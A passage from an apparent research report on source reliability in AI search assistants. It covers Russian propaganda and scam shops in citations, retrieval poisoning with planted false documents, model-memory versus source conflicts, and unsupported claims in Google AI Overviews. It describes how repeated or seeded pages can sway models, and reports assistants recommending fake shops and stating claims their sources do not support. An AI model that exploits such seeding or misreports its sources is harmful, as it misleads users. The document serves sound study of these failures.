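GPT-5 itself determined when to think, so this comparison can't show whether thinking makes a model choose better sources. It plausibly does, because a model that reasons for longer can compare results and search again. But GPT-5 may have used thinking more often on claims that had better sources to begin with. The difference appears within all five topics, so the mix of topics can't explain it, but the mix of claims within each topic still could. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same prompts with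 thinking forced on and then off.

All these assistants date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced the models, so the shares are out of date. The test was also easier than everyday use in one respect, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim, which they won't have done for a new rumour. Both versions of ChatGPT cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89 per cent of conversations.

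### Russian propaganda: seeding or gaps

The assistants did worst on the war in Ukraine, where the four together cited 129 disinformation sources, compared with 88 on climate change and 33 on health. About three quarters of the 129 had ties to Russian propaganda outlets, such as News Pravda.

Researchers disagree about why such sites appear in answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, say a pro-Russian network publishes huge amounts of material so that AI systems will absorb or retrieve it. A 2025 study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* instead attributes their appearance to gaps in reliable coverage. If nobody else has written about a rumour that the network invented, a search for it will find the network's sites.

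The two explanations call for different remedies. If seeding is the main cause, developers should identify the network and block it. If gaps are the main cause, blocking may leave the assistant with nothing or with another poor source, and journalists would help more by writing about the rumours early. Both explanations could be true, since gaps are a good target for anyone who wants to influence an assistant.

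Both explanations predict that propaganda will appear in answers, so finding it there doesn't show which is right. A better test would compare false stories that the network has repeated equally often, some with good coverage elsewhere and some without. If gaps in reliable coverage are the cause, the network should mostly disappear from the answers once a few reliable articles exist. If volume is the cause, it should keep appearing, and more often for stories it has published 500 times than for those it has published five times. Researchers could also repeat the same questions with search switched off to see whether the falsehoods are in the model's weights as well.

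Results also depend on the questions. A tester who builds every prompt from the network's own stories will find the network often, while one who samples the questions people ask about the war may hardly see it. To learn the network's intentions, researchers need evidence from the network itself, such as internal documents, or sites that publish huge amounts and have almost no human readers.

The results of Vykopal and colleagues don't fully fit either account. Every claim they used already had a fact-check, so a complete absence of good pages can't explain why the assistants cited non-credible sources. GPT-4o's share of credible sources was about the same for local claims (69 per cent) as for Russia-Ukraine claims (71 per cent), but its share of non-credible sources was 1.3 per cent for local claims and 4.6 per cent for Russia-Ukraine claims. This suggests that the supply of propaganda matters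 as well as the shortage of good pages. Perplexity's results show a similar pattern, but GPT-5's and Qwen Chat's don't.

However, most of the Russian sites that the assistants cited most often weren't created to influence AI. GPT-5 cited the Russian foreign ministry 18 times and the news site EurAsia Daily 14 times. The main News Pravda address was among the five most cited non-credible sites only for GPT-4o, which cited it eight times. The network uses many addresses, so its total may be higher, but traditional state media seem to account for a good part of the problem.

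### Shops that may not be real

In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, and whether the brands shipped abroad or had regional websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent mentioned it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it.

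*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, of which about 9 per cent contained a risky site and around 5 per cent recommended one. Results were worst for questions about international shipping and regional sites, at 16 per cent, and some assistants invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, as one would expect if a lack of good pages is part of the cause.

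Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it profits when brands worry about fake shops. It also defined risk broadly, counting not only impostors and sellers of suspected fakes but also abandoned web addresses, because a scammer might take them over later. It counted answers even if they told the shopper to stay away. Podqi used its own questions, so the results don't show how many people visited a fake shop or lost money. The overall rate fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the second, so any single figure may go out of date within weeks.

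A narrower definition gives a much lower rate. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counted only links to sites that attackers controlled, and mostly tested questions about how to log in to a company's services. It found such links in 1.7 per cent of 2,905 answers. Each answer contained about seven links, and 0.28 per cent of all links were malicious. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. Netcraft is a security company and has a similar commercial interest.

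Perplexity had the most credible sources in Vykopal and colleagues' test but came last in both of these tests. The tests took place at different times, so Perplexity may have changed between them. News ratings and fact-checks also don't help tell a real shoe shop from a copy, so an assistant that is good at choosing newspapers may still be bad at choosing shops.

### Judging statements instead of sites

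Approved lists and reliability scores rate a page by its source. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that assesses each statement separately. It is designed for questions that need facts from more than one document, where a single false statement can spoil every later step. For example, one test question asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use because of a handshake deal with Walt Disney. Wikipedia gives Donald Duck, but a planted document says the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

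The system first breaks every document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model then rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. When a question comes in, the system combines this rating with the statement's relevance:

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The weight α sets how much relevance counts relative to credibility. The team got the best balance at 0.4, which gives credibility slightly more weight. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a true statement with relevance 0.7 and credibility 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.82, while a false one with relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.2 gets 0.48. A search by relevance alone would rank the false one first.

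Another model then links the most reliable statements into a chain. At each step it either adds the statement that best helps answer the question or stops because it has enough. The system keeps several promising chains in case the first choice was wrong, and the answering model uses the best five chains.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, adding one convincing false document to the Wikipedia pages for each question. On one collection, HotPotQA, an ordinary retrieval system using the small open model Llama 3 8B answered 49.9 per cent of questions correctly without the false document and 19.3 per cent with it. The model answered 18.9 per cent correctly with no documents, so adding the false document removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval.

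ReliableRAG raised the score to as much as 55.1 per cent, but only when the researchers told the system in advance which documents were false. When a model had to rate credibility itself, the best score was 40.3 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for simply discarding documents with low ratings. Across three models and three collections, the version that passes on only the extracted statements beat this simpler approach by between 1.7 percentage points, in the case above, and 9.4. The version that passes on the original documents often did worse than discarding low-rated ones.

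The credibility rating is the weak point. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rating model scored 0.86 at telling planted documents from Wikipedia pages, but only 0.67 at telling statements in the planted documents from statements in the Wikipedia pages. The second score may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because a planted document can contain true statements and the test counted a high rating for those as a mistake.

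A deeper problem is that the rating model judges statements by what it learned in training. This works for the history of Donald Duck, which has hardly changed in decades. But if a passport fee rose last month, the model would probably rate the old $80 as credible and the correct $95 as doubtful, so the method could filter out the page the assistant was searching for. The method also rates statements before anyone asks a question, which is feasible for a fixed collection but not for the whole web. An assistant could rate only the pages a search returns, which would slow the answer, but it would still need a better source than the model's training for checking recent facts.

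## Which claim a model follows when memory and sources disagree

If the search works, the passport office's page listing $95 is in the model's input, but the model still has $80 in its weights, learned from years of older pages. The third premise is that the model will answer $95. But a model that followed every page would also repeat false claims, so a fair test has to include both correct and incorrect sources.

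### Two kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict can arise between the model's memory and a retrieved source, as when the model learned in training that a fee is $80 but the official fee page lists $95. It can also arise between two retrieved sources, as when a search returns both that page and a travel blog that still lists $80. An assistant may well face both conflicts at once, when the blog and the model's memory both disagree with the official page.

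The early experiments looked at memory against a single source. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages from which a model had answered correctly and swapped the answer for another name. In one passage, the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model's job was to read the passage, so the desired answer was Taiwan. They measured how often it fell back on the old answer:

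memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model answered Germany 20 times, Taiwan 60 times and something else 20 times, its ratio would be 25 per cent. One model, trained on questions people typed into Google, gave the original answer in up to 20 per cent of all cases. Another, trained on questions about news articles, did so in up to 75 per cent. Larger models relied on memory more. Further training on passages with swapped names almost eliminated this reliance.

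By 2024 the main worry was the opposite, that models accepted too much of what they read. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 61 per cent of the time. Claude Opus did so 31 per cent of the time. When the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, both models adopted the document's answer about 90 per cent of the time. If the test had used only false documents, a model could have passed by ignoring them all.

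The models were less likely to follow a wrong document when the error was large. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated adults was 20 milligrams, while the reference document gave 30. When Wu and colleagues changed the document to 45, the model answered 45. When they changed it to 300, it answered 20. Models are therefore better protected against absurd errors than against believable ones, and a believable error in a drug dose may do more harm because the patient won't notice it either. The models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer, though the effect was modest. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

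### How newer models treat a false document

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 quiz questions, mostly about films and books. He put a false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director. In another version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. On 100 of the questions, he also told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

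| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer every time. The developer's instructions therefore mattered more than anything else he varied.

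The middle column is relevant to ordinary conversations. If an assistant has already told someone that a passport costs $80, and the person then pastes in the official page, the model may be less likely to give the page's figure than if it had seen the page first. Resistance to changing an answer was strongest for well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95 per cent of obscure subjects but only 71 per cent of well-known ones.

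Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40 per cent, so these models often had no right answer to abandon. In a version where the prompt merely reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it abandoned about 98 per cent of its right answers, the same share as its wrong ones. Llama was more likely to keep its right answers, abandoning 57 per cent of them compared with 83 per cent of its wrong ones.

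These were bare sentences without a developer's instructions, and the companies have since released newer models. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. On average, the models kept to memory in about 30 per cent of the conflicts about capitals, and larger models did so more often. But rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it, which is a problem for open-web retrieval because false pages are usually fluent.

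A model's apparent certainty, such as giving the same answer every time, is also a poor guide to whether it will keep that answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. How well the model knew related facts was a better predictor. When the team showed it wrong answers from other AI agents, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on questions where it knew the related facts well and by 28.8 points where it knew them less well.

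*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow a source that contradicts their memory when the fact changes over time, as a passport fee does, or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance more consistently than the subject's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and that the number of edits to a subject's entry in a public database did not, but his questions were mostly about things that never change, such as who directed a film. If the 2026 paper's finding holds for current assistants, they are most likely to resist sources on the facts for which they most need them.

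### When two sources disagree

An assistant that retrieves both the fee page and the blog needs some way to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested whether the source's name affects the choice. They used 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

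The researchers used invented facts so that a model could not answer from memory. They took 373 fictional people, places, products and other things, and made 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and asked the model whether version A or B was right. They showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

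Their measure compares the model's choice with and without the source names:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

SP stands for source preference, and P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A when the only options are A and B. Suppose P(A) is 50 per cent when neither table has a source. If P(A) rises to 62 per cent when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The team averaged this preference over all the pairs.

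All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Taken together, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

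Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably reveal this ranking. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the model stated the same preference that its behaviour had shown, but more strongly, and in 38 it reversed a clear preference. To learn how an assistant treats the passport office and the blog, a developer has to give it conflicting pages from the two and look at the answers.

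The ranking looks sensible for passport fees, but it did not hold when the team repeated a weak source. When one government table was set against two identical social media tables, every model preferred the social media version. Two tables from different users shifted the average preference toward social media by 34 points, and two from the same user shifted it by 30. A single table that named both users as its sources shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table.

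The models reacted mostly to a second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence. They should have given more weight to a second user who agreed, since that is at least some new evidence. Anyone who can publish the same story many times, as propaganda networks do, can exploit this weakness. It can also do damage without any bad intent, for instance when a search returns a blog post and two sites that have copied it.

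Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a teacher and trained the other copy to minimise

0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher's unrepeated answer when a table appears twice)

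The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The second trains the model to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. The training sources were newspapers and private people, and the test sources were government agencies and social media users, so the model could not succeed just by memorising how to treat particular kinds of source.

This, together with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent. The largest reduction came from setting a government table against repeated tables with no source, where the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government. When the government was set against social media, the shift fell by 78.3 per cent.

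The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model choosing between two neat tables. The team did not let the models reason before answering, and on the web a copied claim may be reworded. The team also does not settle which sources a model should prefer. A model that generally preferred government sources would have favoured the CDC's misleading page on autism over the consumer group that had the research right.

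### When a model should defer

How much a model should defer to a source depends on how reliable the source and the model's memory are. Suppose the memory is right on 70 per cent of a certain type of question and the source on 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. Only the source is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 per cent of cases, and only the memory in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5 per cent. In the remaining 68 per cent, both are right or both are wrong, so choosing between them doesn't affect accuracy. When exactly one is right, it is therefore the source about 89 per cent of the time (28.5 / 32).

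With m for the reliability of memory and s for that of the source, the general formula is

share of these cases in which the source is right = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + m(1 − s)]

If the source is right 60 per cent of the time and memory 70 per cent, the source alone is right in 18 per cent of cases and memory alone in 28 per cent. When exactly one is right, it is memory in 28 / 46, or about 61 per cent, of cases. Without further information, the model should defer to the source whenever the source is more likely to be right than memory.

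That rule holds even if the errors are not independent, because the share of cases where only the source is right minus the share where only memory is right always equals s − m, although the percentages themselves change. If the model learned the old fee from the blog it now retrieves, memory and the blog will often be wrong together, so their agreement on $80 doesn't confirm that the fee is right.

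The reliability of memory and of the source must both be estimated for the kind of question being asked, since an average over all subjects can be badly misleading. On fees that changed after the knowledge cutoff, memory is almost always wrong, and even a mediocre current page is more trustworthy. On the capital of Poland, memory might be right 99 per cent of the time. If a source is right 95 per cent of the time, memory would be correct in about 84 per cent of the cases where only one of them is right, so a travel guide that names another capital is probably wrong.

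Pages that repeat a claim need the same care. Suppose there are only two possible fees, memory is again right 70 per cent of the time, and three blogs, each right 60 per cent of the time, all contradict it. If the blogs made their errors independently, the chance that all three are right and memory is wrong would be 0.6³ × 0.3, or about 6.5 per cent. The chance of the reverse would be 0.4³ × 0.7, or about 4.5 per cent. The blogs would be right in 59 per cent of such conflicts, so the model should defer to them.

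If two of the blogs copied the third, they add no information. All three are right or wrong together, so the calculation is the same as for one blog, and memory is right in 61 per cent of cases. A model that counted them as three independent sources would switch to the less likely answer. The assistant therefore needs to know where each page got its figure, which is often not given on the page.

### Always follow the source, or weigh it

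A developer can tell the model always to follow the retrieved source, as the British government does when it instructs Claude to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. Or the developer can let the model weigh the source against its memory and other sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance relevant to this choice, though neither gives a fixed rule for it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. Quoted text and the output of tools such as web search have "No Authority", so if the travel blog tells AI systems to recommend its visa service, the model should ignore the instruction. But the ranking covers only instructions, so a model could ignore every instruction on a page and still accept a factual claim such as "an adult passport costs $80".

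OpenAI published a new version of the document on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, notes a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI concedes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so the document is evidence of what the company intends, not of what ChatGPT does.

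*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from its models, comes closer to addressing claims. It asks Claude to use good judgement about search results and documents. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It should treat any instructions in such material as information. Claude is left to decide how much weight to give each source.

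How much a model can gain by weighing its memory against a source depends on the source. The next table uses the reliabilities from the calculation above and, for the weighing model, the rates that Wu and colleagues measured in Claude Opus. Claude Opus followed the document in 90.1 per cent of cases where only the document was right, and kept to its memory in 58.5 per cent of cases where only its memory was right.

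| Policy | Correct answers, source right 95% of the time | Correct answers, source right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the source | 95% | 60% |
| Always keep to memory | 70% | 70% |
| Weigh, with Claude Opus's skill | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| Choose perfectly every time | 98.5% | 88% |

A model that weighs a source against its memory does far better than one that follows the source when the source is poor. It does slightly worse when the source is good, because it rejects correct information more often than it catches errors. Claude Opus is an old model and the real proportions will differ, but the pattern favours following sources in a closed collection and weighing those on the open web against memory.

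Following the source has other advantages in a consumer product. Users can check the answer against the link, and when the passport office corrects its page, the assistant's answers change with it. A shop also wouldn't want an assistant to contradict its returns policy just because most other shops allow 30 days. But every error in the source reaches the user. On the open web, whoever gets a page into the model's input would largely control the answer.

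Weighing offers some protection against such pages, but only if the model's judgement is sound. The experiments give reasons to doubt that judgement, since irrelevant things like wording and repetition can change the outcome. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes existing methods as biased towards either the context or memory. Weighing is also less predictable for users, who can't easily tell why the assistant accepted one page and rejected another.

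A developer can try to improve how a model weighs its memory against a document, but the model may then reject more new facts. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for models' generally higher confidence when they have one, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. The model accepted false documents about a third as often as before but rejected correct ones about four times as often. Accuracy rose overall because the test contained an unusually large number of false documents. The same method could easily lower accuracy for an assistant that mostly reads official pages.

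A model told to "use your own knowledge" might also reject the new passport fee. That instruction made GPT-5.5 reject nearly all of the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test, but he did not try it with true sentences that corrected an outdated memory.

A developer can combine the two policies by choosing between them according to source and subject. The assistant could follow the passport office on fees, which the government decides, but weigh a travel blog's claims about the same fees. Reliability priors like those used in ranking could serve as rough starting weights. When the evidence doesn't settle a conflict, the assistant can give both figures with their sources and dates, which takes the reader a few more seconds but shows the disagreement.

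## Whether an answer says what its sources say

The fourth premise of the argument for grounding is that the answer accurately reports its source. A model can rely on the passport office's page and still misreport it, for example by giving the adult fee as the fee for everyone.

Assistants sometimes find the right page but misstate its contents. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes examples that The New York Times collected. One AI Overview reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it drew on the organization's website, which lists him as a member. Another used the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River as the one west of the city.

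### How researchers measure support

Researchers first split an answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. "An adult passport costs $95 by post and takes three weeks" contains two, and a page might support only the first. The researchers then compare each claim with the pages the answer cites. They label a claim supported if a page states or implies it, contradicted if a page conflicts with it, and absent if no cited page mentions it.

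People can check a few dozen answers by hand. For larger numbers, researchers have a language model check the answers, then review a sample of its judgements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, an xAI model, both to extract the claims and to compare them with the pages.

The model can miss facts when it extracts claims from an overview. One overview of the 2026 American football draft named ESPN first among the channels showing it, but none of the 13 claims the model extracted covers ESPN's main channel. Two annotators reviewed 100 overviews and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 facts. About a sixth of the facts in those overviews therefore never reached the comparison stage.

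The comparison itself was more accurate. The model's verdicts matched the annotators' on 98 of 100 claims, and both mistakes were in Google's favour. The model was right all 60 times it reported a problem, although a sample of 60 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5 per cent.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 searches to Google. The searches covered 19 subject areas and were trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7 per cent of all the searches and 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. From 7,491 overviews, they obtained 98,020 claims that they could check against the cited pages. Claims with either of the first two labels below count as supported.

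| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.61% |
| Vague | A cited page supports the claim only in broader or less precise terms | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m., a time that a page gives for the 2025 ceremony | 4.36% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one page gives 2023 | 1.39% |
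| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page explains that it only loops around it | 2.66% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS, a site that no cited page mentions | 6.98% |

In total, 11.0 per cent of the claims were unsupported, most of them because they didn't appear in the cited pages. Such a claim may well be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the links. The claims that the cited pages contradicted are more serious, because someone who reads only the overview can't tell that its own source contradicts it.

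The unsupported claims were unevenly spread across the overviews. There were none in 41.9 per cent of overviews, but they made up more than half of the claims in 2.7 per cent.

The result also depends on how strictly researchers define "supported". The claim about when the Oscars end counts as supported, although the page that gives the time is about the previous year's ceremony. A stricter judge would consider this the same mistake as citing last year's passport fee.

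### Pages that change or can't be read

Some of the 11.0 per cent probably results from the method. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which often require a login or block automated visits. If an overview took a claim from a YouTube video, they would have found no support for it.

To see how much this could matter, they looked at the absent and contradicted claims, 9,449 in all. Of these, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If every one of the 5,658 was in fact supported, the unsupported share would be

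(9,449 − 5,658 + 1,367) / 98,020 ≈ 5.3 per cent,

where 1,367 is the number of claims on which the cited pages disagreed.

This lower estimate is generous, because an overview that cites one Facebook post among eight links probably didn't take all its doubtful claims from that post. Also, if a cited article contradicts a claim, a video that supports the claim doesn't remove the contradiction.

Pages that change are a separate problem, which the 5.3 per cent doesn't allow for. Only 48 per cent of claims in the climate category had support, because many of those searches were for the day's weather. Google takes its temperatures from a live feed, and the researchers often downloaded the cited page hours or days later, when it showed different numbers. Searches about school closures had the same problem. A passport answer could also fail this way if the fee changed between the answer and the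 check. Saving a copy of each cited page when the assistant answers would solve this, but the company that runs the assistant can do that much more easily than outside researchers can.

### Correct answers with unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the overviews were correct. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test both that and whether the overviews' sources supported them. Webb (2026) reports the results in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

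In early 2026, Oumi assessed 1,609 overviews produced for questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI published with their answers. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview gave the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each sentence. The correct answer appeared in 91 per cent of the overviews, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported. Another 52 per cent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

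The unsupported claim may be separate from the answer itself. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened, and the overview gives the right year from its source but adds a remark about the architect that no cited page contains. Oumi would count this overview as correct but not fully supported, and "untrustworthy" is a harsh word for it. But "correct" applies only to the question asked, so the remark could be false without lowering the 91 per cent.

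Oumi also compared overviews from before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its citations both times.

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37 and 56 per cent are shares of all 158 answers, although The Decoder presents them as shares of the correct ones. About 42 per cent of Gemini 2's correct answers and about 60 per cent of Gemini 3's had an unsupported claim. Gemini 3 answered about eight more questions correctly, which could be chance. The drop of about 22 in correct answers that were fully supported is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, Google can give different overviews for identical searches seconds apart, and Gemini 3 may have written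 longer ones, with more chances to include an unsupported claim.

Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a version it has checked itself, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 per cent of each other.

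That is a fair reply to the complaint about wrong answers, but it doesn't address the one about realism. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, so accuracy on everyday searches is probably higher than 91 per cent. Google's objections apply less to the support figures, because whether a page backs up a sentence doesn't depend on SimpleQA's answers.

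Critics also asked how one AI model can check another. Oumi's staff compared HallOumi's judgements with their own on 25 accurate overviews and found error rates of 0 and about 3 per cent for the two kinds of mistake. This is only weak reassurance, because the sample is small and Oumi sells the technology.

### Why the studies disagree

Sources supported 89 per cent of claims in the first study and 67 per cent in Oumi's. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found even less support. It submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked 12,175 cited statements with a public version of HallOumi, which judged 47.1 per cent of them supported. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages gave that advice.

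Agnoli and colleagues then had people judge 100 of the statements. HallOumi recognised 76.1 per cent of those that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9 per cent of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). Because it wrongly rejected so many sound statements, its support rate was too low. The standard correction is

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

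= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 56.7 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 per cent, because HallOumi's errors were estimated from only 100 statements. The rate also leaves out factual statements that Google gave no citation for, which made up another fifth of everything in the overviews.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
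|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult quiz questions | Detailed health questions |
| Claims or statements checked | 98,020 | 4,876 | 12,175 |
| Where support could come from | Any page the overview cited | The passages the links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Checking model | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

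Which text a test accepts as support probably matters a good deal. Many links in AI Overviews open a page at a particular passage, and Oumi checked answers against only those passages. If a link points to "$95" and the words "by post" come two paragraphs later, an answer that correctly included "by post" could fail Oumi's test. It would pass Xu and colleagues' test, which accepted support from anywhere in any cited page. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may use other text from the same pages, or sources it doesn't show.

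The choice of questions also affects the results. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 per cent of health claims, the highest of any subject, but these came from only 74 overviews on trending searches. The questions that Agnoli and colleagues used averaged 44 words and often described one person's situation, which few web pages will match. Complexity alone can't explain the whole gap, because support in the Agnoli sample fell only from 52.2 per cent on the simplest questions to 46.3 per cent on the most complex. Running both checking models on the same overviews would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

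The first two studies' results are much closer if we count whole overviews instead of individual claims. Every claim had support in 41.9 per cent of overviews in the first study, and 39 per cent of overviews in Oumi's were correct and fully supported. The first study extracted about 13 claims per overview and Oumi about three, so each overview in the first had many more chances to contain an unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, we would expect full support in about 0.89¹³ ≈ 22 per cent of overviews in the first study and 0.67³ ≈ 30 per cent in Oumi's. The actual figures are higher because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

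### Whether better sources would improve support

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sites that AI Overviews cite with that of the ordinary results on the same page. On the PC1 scale, which combines several sets of expert ratings, the cited sites averaged 0.732 and the ordinary results 0.611. Only 60 per cent of the overviews' links and 49 per cent of the ordinary ones had a score.

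This advantage depends heavily on which links are counted. It remained among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check also rates. But among sites covered by another set of ratings, the PC1 averages were 0.835 and 0.827. Among sites covered by a third measure, based on links between news sites, the PC1 averages were 0.791 and 0.786, and the difference on the third measure itself was not significant.

AI Overviews probably score higher than ordinary results mainly because they cite fewer social media posts and videos, not because they choose better newspapers. Unvetted posts and videos made up 41 per cent of the ordinary results but only 14 per cent of the overviews' links, and sites that host them tend to score low (Facebook gets 0.407).

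For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. They compared the pages cited by the overviews with the first five ordinary results, leaving out videos and most discussion threads. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six quality criteria, including whether the page had a qualified author or a recognised institution behind it. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

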